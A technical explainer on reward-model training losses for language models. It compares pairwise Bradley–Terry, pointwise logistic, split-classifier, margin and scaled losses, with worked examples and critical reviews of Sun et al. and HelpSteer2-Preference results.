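The proof starts with the ranking regret from putting two items in the wrong order, which is proportional to the difference between their true probabilities. If the items have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a model can reverse them only if its errors on the two add up to at least 0.1. The ranking regret is therefore at most the model's average error in probability, divided by p(1 − p).

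The next step relates the error in probability to the loss. Agarwal calls a loss strongly proper if its regret is at least some fixed positive multiple of the squared error in probability. For cross-entropy, that multiple is 2. In Roitman's example, with a true probability of 0.7, predicting 0.9 raises the average loss by 0.15, which is above the required minimum of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The average error is at most the square root of the average squared error, and combining these inequalities gives the bound.

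The bounds are too loose to predict the performance of a particular model. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, a logistic regret of 0.01 guarantees a ranking regret of at most 0.20 by the first bound and 0.28 by the second. If 10% of items are positive, the second bound gives 0.79, which is useless because even a random order has a ranking error of only 0.5. Agarwal obtains a faster rate when the items' probabilities are well spread out, where the exponent on the logistic regret can rise from ½ towards ⅔.

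Both bounds concern pairs from the whole dataset, but they also hold for the responses to a single prompt if p is the share of those responses that are correct and the regret is measured on that prompt alone. The second bound is then weakest for prompts that the generator almost always or almost never gets right.

### Which pairwise losses rank correctly

A pairwise surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the best possible ranking, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Being a good classification loss isn't sufficient, because the gaps between scores must be additive. For example, if items A, B and C have probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.25 of being positive, the odds that A rather than B is the positive one are 6 to 1, the odds for B against C are 2 to 1, and the odds for A against C are 12 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product 6 × 2 = 12 into the sum 1.79 + 0.69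 = 2.48, which matches how score gaps combine.

For the squared loss (1 − d)², where d is the gap, the ideal gap for a pair is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the first item is the positive one. The ideal gaps are 0.71 for A and B, 0.33 for B and C, and 0.85 for A and C. In any set of scores, the first two gaps must add up to the third. Since 0.71 + 0.33 is more than 0.85, no set of scores can produce all three ideal gaps, and the trained scores are a compromise.

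Menon and Williamson proved which strictly proper composite losses avoid such a compromise for every possible dataset. They are the losses that convert scores into probabilities with a sigmoid, possibly after multiplying the scores by a constant. The family includes the logistic loss and the exponential loss, e^(−d), whose ideal scores are half those of the logistic loss. Its members don't have to be convex or treat the two classes symmetrically. The same theory shows that four seemingly different risks from ranking and probability estimation have equivalent minimisers.

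Uematsu and Lee proved that a compromise still produces the right order for any pairwise loss that is convex and differentiable, never increases with the gap, and is decreasing at a gap of zero. The scores are then an increasing function of η, and the exact function depends on the data. Menon and Williamson give conditions that also cover the squared loss when the number of distinct items is finite.

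| Pairwise loss | Formula | Ideal score | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−d)) | logit η + constant | Yes |
| Exponential | e^(−d) | ½ logit η + constant | Yes |
| Squared | (1 − d)² | Increasing in η, depends on the data | Yes, for finitely many items |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − d)² | Increasing in η, depends on the data | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | Steps, often with ties | Not in general |

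Neither result covers the hinge loss, because it isn't a proper composite loss and has a corner at a gap of 1. If each pair's gap could be chosen separately, the ideal gap would be exactly 1 in favour of the likelier item, however large or small its advantage. But if A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, A must score 2 above C. Uematsu and Lee show that for a finite or countable set of items, the ideal hinge scores rise in steps of 0 or 1, apart from special cases with more than one solution. A step of 0 ties items that should have different ranks.

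Suppose three equally common kinds of response are correct with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would rank them in the right order, with a total hinge loss of 1.06 when each possible pair is weighted by its probability. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 tie the two weaker kinds but reduce the loss to 1.04. Separating those two would reduce the loss on pairs between them by 0.10, but it would also widen the gap between the weakest and strongest kinds, adding 0.12 from pairs where the weakest response is correct and the strongest is wrong.

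Uematsu and Lee calculated how much the hinge loss raises ranking error in a simple case with one feature, where positive items follow a normal distribution around 1 and negative items one around −1. The best possible ranking error is 0.079, and the hinge loss gives 0.089. They also used about 97,000 film ratings to train models to rank ratings of 4 or 5 above lower ones. A pointwise logistic model had the highest average AUC in every setting, and pairwise hinge training generally did worse than either pointwise logistic or pairwise exponential training. The difference may be small for large reward models, since hinge was only half a point behind Bradley–Terry in the *Skywork-Reward* comparison.

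### Limited models and limited data

The agreement between pointwise and pairwise losses assumes that the model can represent the ideal score. Training a more limited model means accepting some errors to avoid others, and the two losses can lead to different trade-offs. In an extreme case, they can produce opposite rankings.

Suppose a model scores responses using only their length. On easy problems, half the responses are one page long and correct 80% of the time, and half are two pages long and correct 90% of the time. On hard problems, half are two pages long and correct 10% of the time, and half are three pages long and correct 20% of the time. Longer responses are therefore more likely to be correct within each group of problems. But if easy and hard problems are equally common, the overall share of correct responses falls from 80% at one page to 50% at two and 20% at three. Training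 with the pointwise logistic loss therefore lowers the score by 1.39 for each additional page. The pairwise logistic loss, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same problem, instead raises it by 0.81 per page.

Best-of-N with the pointwise model would choose the worse kind of response on every problem. The pairwise model would choose the better kind, but its scores would be a poor guide to which problems got correct answers. This difference depends partly on pairing responses to the same problem. Pairs drawn from the whole dataset would also teach the model to subtract 1.39 per page, because they include comparisons between easy and hard problems. A language model can learn much of a problem's difficulty from the prompt, so a complete reversal is unlikely, but the same conflict can still affect the part of the difficulty it fails to learn.

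With limited data, the two losses can lead to different rankings even when the model is flexible enough. Agarwal leaves open which loss converges to the best ranking faster, and under what conditions. Training on same-prompt pairs uses fewer of the prompts, but training on single labels also requires the model to learn b(x).

In experiments with small linear models, neither the pairwise nor the single-item logistic loss was consistently better. Menon and Williamson trained the same kind of model with each loss. On a dataset of radar signals, the average AUC was 0.916 with the pairwise loss and 0.911 with the single-item loss. On a housing dataset, it was 0.728 with the pairwise loss and 0.760 with the single-item loss. They used only five random splits of each dataset, and the results varied between splits by more than these differences.

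Kotłowski and colleagues compared the pointwise logistic loss with the pairwise hinge loss. On artificial data, the hinge loss did slightly better with balanced classes and the logistic loss with unbalanced ones, but the differences were at most about 0.01. The hinge loss had the lower ranking error on seven of eleven real datasets, and the logistic loss on the other four. The largest gap was 0.315 for the hinge loss against 0.382 for the logistic loss. A loss that isn't consistent can therefore do better in practice, since consistency only describes what happens with unlimited data and a flexible model.

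### Dependent labels

The derivation of the identity multiplied η by 1 − η′, which is only valid if the two labels are independent. Shared prompt difficulty makes the labels dependent, but this doesn't cause a problem for the pairwise loss because it adds the same amount to both logits. Other kinds of dependence can make a model trained with the pairwise loss rank responses wrongly, even with unlimited data.

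Suppose graders with different standards each judge three responses to a prompt, A, B and C. 35% accept only A, 30% accept A and B, 30% accept B and C, and 5% accept none. A is therefore acceptable to 65% of graders, B to 60% and C to 30%, so the right order is A, B, C. Minimizing the pointwise logistic loss gives scores of 0.62, 0.41 and −0.85, which rank the responses correctly.

The pairwise logistic loss compares each response a grader accepted with each one the same grader rejected. A beats B for 35% of graders and loses to B for 30%. But C beats A for 30% of graders and never beats B, because every grader who accepts C also accepts B. Raising B's score therefore lowers the loss on pairs of B and C. With C's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.10 for A and 1.33 for B, so B ranks above A.

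Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, studied this problem for items with several labels, such as a photograph that shows both a beach and a sunset. The task is to rank the possible labels for each item. Gao and Zhou had already proved that the common pairwise surrogates, including the pairwise logistic loss, are inconsistent for this task. Dembczyński and colleagues proved that the pointwise logistic loss is consistent and gave a regret bound for it.

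The reason is that the right order depends only on each label's own probability. For labels i and j,

P(i yes, j no) − P(i no, j yes) = P(i yes) − P(j yes)

because the cases where both are present cancel. The pointwise loss uses only the probabilities on the right. The pairwise logistic loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities on the left, which also reflects how often the labels occur together.

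In their tests on artificial data, the pointwise and pairwise logistic losses did about equally well when labels were independent, and the pointwise loss had a small but consistent advantage when they were dependent. The pointwise loss also had the lower ranking error on three of five real datasets. On the largest dataset, which had 101 possible labels, its error was 0.047, compared with 0.061 for the pairwise loss. The pairwise loss had the lower error on the other two datasets, by less than 0.002.

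This problem is most likely for a verifier when one person or program judges several responses by a standard that varies from case to case. Assigning each response a different, randomly chosen grader would remove the dependence caused by graders' standards.

### Labels that record a comparison

Every result so far requires a label that describes the item itself, such as "this program passes its tests", where η is the probability that the label is true. The label "this response won" also depends on the opponent. Suppose one response has a Bradley–Terry score of 1 and always faces a response with a score of 2, while another has a score of 0 and always faces one with a score of −1. The first wins 27% of the time and the second wins 73%, although the first is better.

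Engineers train classifiers on wins and losses, but the identity doesn't guarantee that the scores will rank responses correctly. If all responses to a prompt are compared with alternatives from the same distribution, a response with a higher Bradley–Terry score is more likely to win, so the ideal classifier ranks them correctly. A classifier score of zero then means an even chance of winning such a comparison, so a bad response can score above zero if the alternatives were worse.

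## Splitting preference pairs into wins and losses: a comparison over 12,000 runs

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how well a classifier trained on wins and losses works in practice. They break up each preference pair, label the winner positive and the loser negative, and train an ordinary classifier on the single responses. The classifier's logit then serves as the reward. For a winner with score r_w and a loser with score r_l, the two losses they compare are

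pairwise: −log σ(r_w − r_l)

split: −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

The paper's formula for the pairwise loss lacks the logarithm and the minus sign, evidently by mistake, since Sun and colleagues call the loss binary cross-entropy. The split loss is the same cross-entropy that came last among the eight losses in the *Skywork-Reward* comparison, but here it outperformed the pairwise loss in most of the settings tested.

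### Order consistency

Best-of-N only requires scores to rank responses in the right order, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency. If two responses have true rewards r₁ and r₂, their learned scores s₁ and s₂ must satisfy (s₁ − s₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0. The pairwise loss is a harder objective because it also fits the probability of each preference.

Researchers can observe annotators' choices but not the true rewards. The paper assumes that an annotator picks the better response with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in true reward and ξ is any increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases. Under this assumption, the researchers prove that if a model nearly always agrees with the annotators, it also tends to agree with the true order.

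The theorem's guarantee is weak. If annotators are right at least 98% of the time on every pair and the model agrees with 99% of their labels, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders at least 60% of pairs correctly. A simpler argument guarantees at least 97%, because the model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the annotators (1% of labels) or where they are wrong themselves (at most 2%). The theorem also requires agreement above 85%, but annotators in the paper's default experiments mislabel about 28% to 30% of pairs, so even a perfect model would agree with only about 70% to 72% of new labels.

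### The union bound

The step from pairs to single responses rests on a union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of two errors is at most the sum of their separate chances. A classifier that calls the winner positive and the loser negative has put the pair in the right order. Therefore

P(wrong order) ≤ P(winner called negative) + P(loser called positive)

and reducing the classification errors lowers a ceiling on the ranking error. The paper writes the inequality for the chances of being right, where it is true but useless, since a ceiling on success guarantees nothing.

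The losses obey a similar inequality. Multiplying out two brackets gives

(1 + e^(−r_w)) · (1 + e^(r_l)) = 1 + e^(r_l − r_w) + e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l)

The logarithm of the left side is the split loss, and the logarithm of the first two terms on the right is the pairwise loss. The last two terms are positive, so the split loss is always larger than the pairwise loss. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this bound for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The bound is tight when the winner's score is far above zero and the loser's is far below. Many pairs cannot meet this condition if good losers and poor winners must be scored on the same scale.

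### Four responses and a slope of 0.08

Suppose two responses to one prompt have qualities of 9 and 8, and two responses to another prompt have qualities of 2 and 1. Annotators choose the better response in each pair, so 9 and 2 are wins, and 8 and 1 are losses. A classifier takes only the quality q as input and computes a score wq + b.

The qualities lie symmetrically around 5, so the best score has the form w(q − 5). Setting the slope of the split loss to zero gives

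4σ(−4w) = 3σ(3w)

and the solution is w ≈ 0.08.

| Quality | Label | Score | Predicted chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Win | 0.32 | 58% |
| 8 | Loss | 0.24 | 56% |
| 2 | Win | −0.24 | 44% |
| 1 | Loss | −0.32 | 42% |

The slope is nearly flat because a response of quality 8 is labelled a loss and one of quality 2 a win, so high quality is only weak evidence of winning. The classifier misclassifies half the winners and half the losers. The union bound therefore allows a ranking error of up to 100%, even though both pairs are in the right order.

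With the pairwise loss, b cancels and both pairs have a quality gap of 1, so each contributes −log σ(w). This keeps falling as the slope w grows, so training pushes w up without limit. Label noise would prevent this. If annotators got 30% of these comparisons wrong, the best pairwise slope would be logit(0.7) ≈ 0.85, and the classifier's slope would drop to 0.03.

Unlike a verifier's true-or-false labels, splitting gives each prompt exactly one win and one loss, so the difficulty of prompts can't reverse the slope for a single feature, as it could when a model judged solutions by their length. The classifier's slope and the pairwise slope are both positive whenever winners have more of the feature than losers on average. With several features, the two losses can weight them differently. The classifier tends to give less weight to a feature that varies widely between prompts, since most of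 that variation is unrelated to which response won.

A classifier that can distinguish the prompts can avoid the flattening by placing its threshold at 8.5 for one prompt and 1.5 for the other. Its slope would then also grow without limit. Real reward models take both the prompt and the response as input, so they fall somewhere between these cases.

### The chance of beating a random opponent

With enough data, the classifier's logit approaches the logit of the probability that a response wins its comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with score r wins with probability

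P(win) = average of σ(r − r′) over opponents with scores r′

This average rises with r, so the logit preserves the order in the experiments. There, all responses to a prompt are compared with the same pool of opponents, because both responses in an ordinary pair are random samples from one language model.

Converting scores to win logits changes the distances between them. If half the opponents score 0 and half score 4, responses with scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 have win logits of −1.05, 0, 1.05 and 2.74. The first two gaps of 2 shrink to 1.05, and the last shrinks to 1.69.

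Sun and colleagues link the two scores through Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to the function of an average. It gives

logit P(win) ≥ r − log(average of e^(r′))

The last term is the same for every response compared against this pool, so the win logit is at least the Bradley–Terry score minus a constant. This lower bound alone doesn't establish the order, since the true win logits could exceed it by different amounts.

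### Convergence of Bradley–Terry networks

The paper also examines why the pairwise loss works with so few comparisons. Estimating separate scores for N competitors from random matches requires on the order of N log N matches or more. A public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. A reward model's training data usually has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears once.

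The answer is that the network doesn't estimate each score separately. It computes the score from an embedding, a list of d numbers that summarises the prompt and response, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar texts. Sun and colleagues assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that few comparisons are extremely one-sided. They also assume a sparse network of suitable size that comes close to the lowest possible training loss. Then the error in its predicted preference probabilities approaches zero as the number of comparisons n grows, and its scores approach the true rewards up to a constant. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks like

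n^(−(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d))

where β measures the smoothness of the reward and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare one-sided comparisons are.

For realistic embeddings, the bound falls extremely slowly as data is added. With β = 2, α = 1 and d = 2,000, doubling the data lowers it by about 0.14%. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but it explains little about why the method works with 40,000 labels, and it covers only the pairwise loss.

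### How the runs worked

The experiments used three open language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in its original form and after fine-tuning on demonstrations generated by GPT-4. The prompts came from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, which each have about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. Every model generated 10 responses to each training prompt and 500 to each test prompt.

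Gemma 2B turned all of these texts into embeddings, which stayed fixed. The three small scoring models took only the embeddings as input. Two used the same three-layer neural network design, one trained with the pairwise loss and the other with the split loss. The third used the split loss with LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. Sun and colleagues considered neural networks the only practical choice for the pairwise loss, although LightGBM also offers a ranking objective based on pairs.

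Open-source reward models simulated human annotators. They scored both responses, and the simulation marked the higher-scoring one as better with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in scores and β here is the annotator's skill. Six values of β from 0.5 to 10 gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. These labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with true scores equal to β times the reward, so the data met the assumption behind the pairwise loss.

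In the test, each scoring model picked one of 500 responses as the best, and the reward model that had supplied the labels graded that response. The researchers report how much higher this grade was than the grade for the language model's ordinary output.

The comparison combines six language models, two datasets, three ways of choosing pairs, six noise levels, three scoring models, four amounts of data and five random seeds, for a total of 12,960 runs. Because the embeddings are stored, repeating all the runs takes about 50 hours on a machine with 128 processor cores. A follow-up paper, *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025), argues for this kind of reward-model research, which needs no graphics processors. But the runs are far from independent. They share two sets of prompts, one embedding model and one set of network settings, so a peculiarity of any of these could affect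 thousands of results.

### Noise decides the winner

In the default setting, with 40,000 labels of which about 28% to 30% were wrong, both classifiers generally chose better responses than the pairwise network. The neural network and the decision trees did about equally well with the split loss, so the gain doesn't depend on using trees. Two other measures gave the same result: how often a model's choice beat the median response, and the choice's percentile among all 500 responses. At the same noise level, the classifiers also led at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

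The pairwise network did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but its performance fell more as errors increased. According to the appendix, it was better or level below a slightly higher threshold of 15%. The experiments tested no error rates between 14% and 28%, so they don't show where in that range the classifiers overtake the pairwise network.

A longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), adds prompts from two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, with the same general result. These runs reuse the reward model that labelled and graded the Helpful responses, so they don't test whether the result holds with a different one.

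Sun and colleagues attribute the classifiers' lead to the variance of what each method has to learn. The probability that response i beats response j depends on both responses, while the probability that i wins depends only on i. The second probability therefore has lower variance, and they conclude that it is a less noisy target.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A response with score 2 whose opponents score 0 or 4 equally often wins 88% of the time against the weaker opponent and 12% against the stronger, or 50% overall. A pairwise model can predict most of these results because its input includes the opponent, but for a classifier, which is given only the response, each label is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Averaging over opponents makes the target flatter and the labels noisier.

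Overfitting is a likelier explanation. The pairwise loss rewards ever larger score gaps, even when the labels are wrong, and a network with layers of 1,024 and 512 units is large enough to fit errors among 40,000 labels. The conflicting labels that flatten a classifier's scores also keep them from becoming extreme. Picking from 500 responses would make the difference more visible, because the top-scoring response in such a large set is often one the model overrates. If overfitting is the cause, better settings for the pairwise network could remove much of its disadvantage. Both networks stopped training when they stopped improving, but they shared one untuned configuration, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning would probably improve performance.

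Work on larger reward models fits this explanation. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models trained with the pairwise loss generalise poorly to unseen inputs, mainly because the lengths of their hidden representations vary too widely. They keep the pairs and add a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each batch towards zero. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) handles wrong labels by using two reward models to review each other's training data, and reports gains of up to 9.94 points on RewardBench when 40% of labels are wrong. Changing the loss is one of several ways to cope with noise.

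### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, but neither loss requires the prompts to match. Sun and colleagues also drew pairs of responses to different prompts and had the simulated annotators judge which response had the higher reward.

The paper argues for comparing responses to different prompts because larger reward differences are easier to judge. If the rewards of responses to one prompt are normally distributed with variance 1, and β is 1, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average reward also varies between prompts, with variance 3, the rewards of responses drawn from the whole dataset have variance 4, and annotators label 77.8% of pairs correctly. The paper proves that cross-prompt pairs are at least as easy to label on average for any symmetric distribution with a single peak, provided that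 annotators' accuracy rises with the reward gap at a diminishing rate.

Cross-prompt labels improved the choice among 500 responses for both losses and both datasets. Two artificial settings help explain why. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses to a prompt, same-prompt training often produced nearly useless reward models, and cross-prompt pairs helped greatly. When they paired the best response with the worst, the advantage mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen pairs had average reward gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data may also have too little contrast between responses.

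Cross-prompt pairs also remove the conflict in the example with four responses. Both 9 and 8 beat both 2 and 1, so high quality always goes with winning and the classifier's slope can grow freely. Every response is now compared with responses from the whole dataset, so the win logit means the same thing for every prompt. The drawback is that the labels include no direct comparison between 9 and 8, so the model has to infer their order from what distinguishes good responses from bad ones in general.

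Wide gaps also have a drawback. When one response almost always wins, a tiny error in the predicted probability means a large error in the score. At a gap of 5, the same small error in probability shifts the estimated gap 38 times as much as at a gap of 0. The convergence analysis therefore recommends comparing responses of fairly similar quality. However, the experiments suggest that with noisy labels and a best-of-500 test, the benefit of more accurate labels outweighs this drawback.

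People may not be able to supply cross-prompt labels, however. A reward model can score an apology and a recipe on the same scale, but an annotator would have to decide what it means for one to be better than the other. The simulated labels may also be unreliable. Most reward models are trained on same-prompt pairs, which don't determine how scores for different prompts compare. If the reward model that supplied the labels was trained this way, some cross-prompt labels would reflect arbitrary differences in score level between prompts.

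### Fine-tuned models, human labels and reinforcement learning

Engineers usually train the whole language model, so its hidden representations adapt to the loss. The *Skywork-Reward* comparison did this, and the split loss did clearly worse than the pairwise loss. Label quality might explain why the two studies disagree, since the *Skywork-Reward* team carefully selected its 80,000 pairs, and the pairwise loss does better with clean labels in both studies. But the studies also differ in model size, test and label source. Fine-tuning whole models with both losses at several levels of label noise would separate these causes.

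The choice of loss for human labels depends mainly on their error rate, which annotators' agreement helps to estimate. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, the error rate is 16%. If they make mistakes only on pairs where they are guessing, it is 27%. The experiments tested no error rates between 14% and 28%, and the better loss switches somewhere in that range. Both estimates fall within it, so the simulations don't show which loss suits data like InstructGPT's. Human mistakes also differ from simulated ones because people share biases, such as a liking for long answers, that more data won't average out.

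Human feedback can supply yes-or-no labels without splitting pairs. *RLBFF* (2025) trains a reward model on responses labelled "Yes" if all three annotators found them mostly or perfectly helpful, and "No" if all three found them slightly helpful or not helpful. It compares such models with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. Under a rule like this, the responses of quality 9 and 8 would both be positive and those of quality 2 and 1 both negative. The labels would no longer contradict each other, but they would not record which of two good responses is better.

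Developers have largely kept the pairwise loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses a scaled version to train 70-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the ordinary version as part of the standard recipe.

Sun and colleagues tested only best-of-500, because reinforcement learning would have meant fine-tuning a separate language model for each of the 12,000 settings. They write that an increasing transformation of the reward "won't affect optimization results". This is true for best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning in general, so order consistency may not be enough for a reward model used in reinforcement learning.

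Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the speed of reinforcement learning depends on how much the reward varies among the responses that the language model is likely to write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still give likely responses almost equal scores, in which case a much less accurate reward model can train the language model faster. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the learned reward spread the responses' scores further apart.

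The size of the reward gaps also affects the trained model. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the original language model. The ideal result multiplies the original odds between two responses by e^(gap/λ). With λ = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by 2.7, while a gap of 0.08 multiplies them by only 1.08. A win logit shrinks some gaps more than others, so engineers can't restore them all by rescaling the rewards or lowering λ, as they could if the shrinkage were uniform.

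## HelpSteer2: ratings and preferences collected on the same responses

Sun and colleagues made labels for single responses by splitting comparisons. Having annotators both rate and compare the same responses allows a fairer test of the losses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that no public dataset had suitable labels of both kinds for the same responses, so researchers had to compare models trained on different texts or convert one kind of label into the other. The team, at Nvidia, collected both kinds for the same responses and trained reward models on each.

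### Annotation and filtering

The dataset has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other. "Slightly better" was for minor differences between equally correct responses, and "much better" for cases such as a correct answer against a wrong one. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look for small differences.

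Three to five people compared most pairs, using labels from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). For each pair, the team kept the three labels closest to each other, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. It discarded the 10% of pairs whose three closest labels spanned more than two points. For example, a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3 was discarded because its closest three labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. The team dropped another 22% of pairs because their averages rounded to zero, as with labels of −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

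Filtering raised agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes labels that disagree. The filter also seems to have helped training, since the team's best recipe scored 93.7 on RewardBench with filtering and 92.7 when the team kept the pairs with widely spread labels.

The ratings and the preferences mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference label and the difference in helpfulness ratings. However, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A five-point scale is too coarse to record these preferences.

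### Squared error and three pairwise losses

For a response with score s and rating t, the regression loss has a slope of 2(s − t), so the correction is proportional to the error and changes direction when the score passes the rating. If the model gives a score of 4 to a response rated 3, training therefore lowers that score, even if the response is the better one in its pair. A pairwise loss never lowers the winner's score relative to the loser's.

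Wang and colleagues trained one regression model to predict all five ratings and another to predict only helpfulness. They also trained reward models with three pairwise losses. With d for the gap r_w − r_l, and m for the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), these are

plain: −log σ(d)

margin: −log σ(d − m)

scaled: −m · log σ(d)

The margin loss comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its family of language models. Meta's annotators marked each preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The researchers subtracted a larger margin for stronger preferences, to teach the reward model to separate clearly different responses by a larger gap. They report that the margin improved the accuracy of their helpfulness model, especially on clearly different pairs, which were already the easiest. The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators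 on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's own test set and on 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. Meta later dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished once there was more data.

Wang and colleagues devised the scaled loss. It has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, as in the earlier example, so the gap d is 0.8. Annotators marked the preferred response as much better, so the strength m is 3. The plain loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.371, the margin loss is −log σ(−2.2) = 2.305, and the scaled loss is 3 × 0.371 = 1.113. The effect on training depends on the slope of the loss, and the table gives the size of that slope for a pair of strength 3 at three gaps.

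| Loss | Loss at d = 0.8 | Slope at d = −3 | Slope at d = 0.8 | Slope at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.371 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 2.305 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 1.113 | 2.86 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

At a gap of 0.8, the margin loss is twice the scaled loss, but their gradients are nearly equal. At the extremes, the scaled loss has its largest gradients on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, while the margin loss keeps widening gaps that are already large and in the right direction.

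Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin's high loss on correctly ordered pairs could drive the model away from correct predictions. But the slope of the loss means that a training step on a single pair always widens that pair's gap in the right direction. Any harm would have to be indirect, if widening easy gaps used capacity that the model needed for other pairs. They argue more convincingly that scaling helps because it gives the least weight to pairs with only a slight difference, where annotators make more mistakes.

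Both changes also alter the meaning of a gap between two scores. Suppose annotators split 90 to 10 over a kind of pair and always mark the difference as 3. The best gap, meaning the one that minimises the expected loss, is 2.20 (the log odds) under both the plain and the scaled loss, but 5.08 under the margin loss. If instead 60% find response A slightly better and 40% find response B much better, the best gap is 0.41 in favour of A with the plain loss and 0.40 in favour of A with the margin loss. With the scaled loss it is 0.69 in favour of B, because B's supporters have a total weight of 1.2 against 0.6 for A's. The scaled loss can therefore favour a response that a minority strongly prefers over one that the majority slightly prefers.

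### Scores on RewardBench

All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. The scores are from October 2024.

| Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain pairwise | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
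| Margin pairwise | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled pairwise | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on pairs were 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength.

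The best results came from using both ratings and preferences, with the helpfulness model as the starting point for pairwise training. Of the pairwise losses, only the scaled one improved on the starting model's score of 93.0. The team then used a technique called ExPO, which moves the weights further in the direction that pairwise training had moved them, and reached 94.1 after trying nearly 30 step sizes. Some later systems combine a rating objective and a pairwise objective in a single loss.

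One control experiment suggests that the new labels mattered more than the second stage of training. When the team ran the second stage on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, again with the scaled loss, the model scored 92.9, no better than before. The preferences therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack, which is consistent with 45.5% of equally rated pairs having a clear winner.

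Although the prompts and responses came from the same collection, the comparison isn't perfectly matched. The regression models were trained for two passes over ratings of about 20,000 responses. The pairwise models were trained for one pass over 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 responses, because a second pass led to overfitting.

### What a one-point gap is worth

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, but only 456 are in Chat Hard, where these models differ most. At these accuracies, each average has a standard error of about half a point from the sampling of tasks. The models answer the same tasks, so the error in the difference between two of them is smaller than it would be for independent samples, but a gap of 0.3 points is still very weak evidence of a real difference. The 1.2-point gain from scaling is more likely to be real, although it combines improvements in Chat Hard and Safety with a 1.9-point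 drop in Reasoning.

How the team chose its models adds to the uncertainty. For each loss, it tried three learning rates, compared up to four checkpoints per run, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. The best of up to twelve checkpoints will look somewhat better than a typical one, by an amount that varies by chance.

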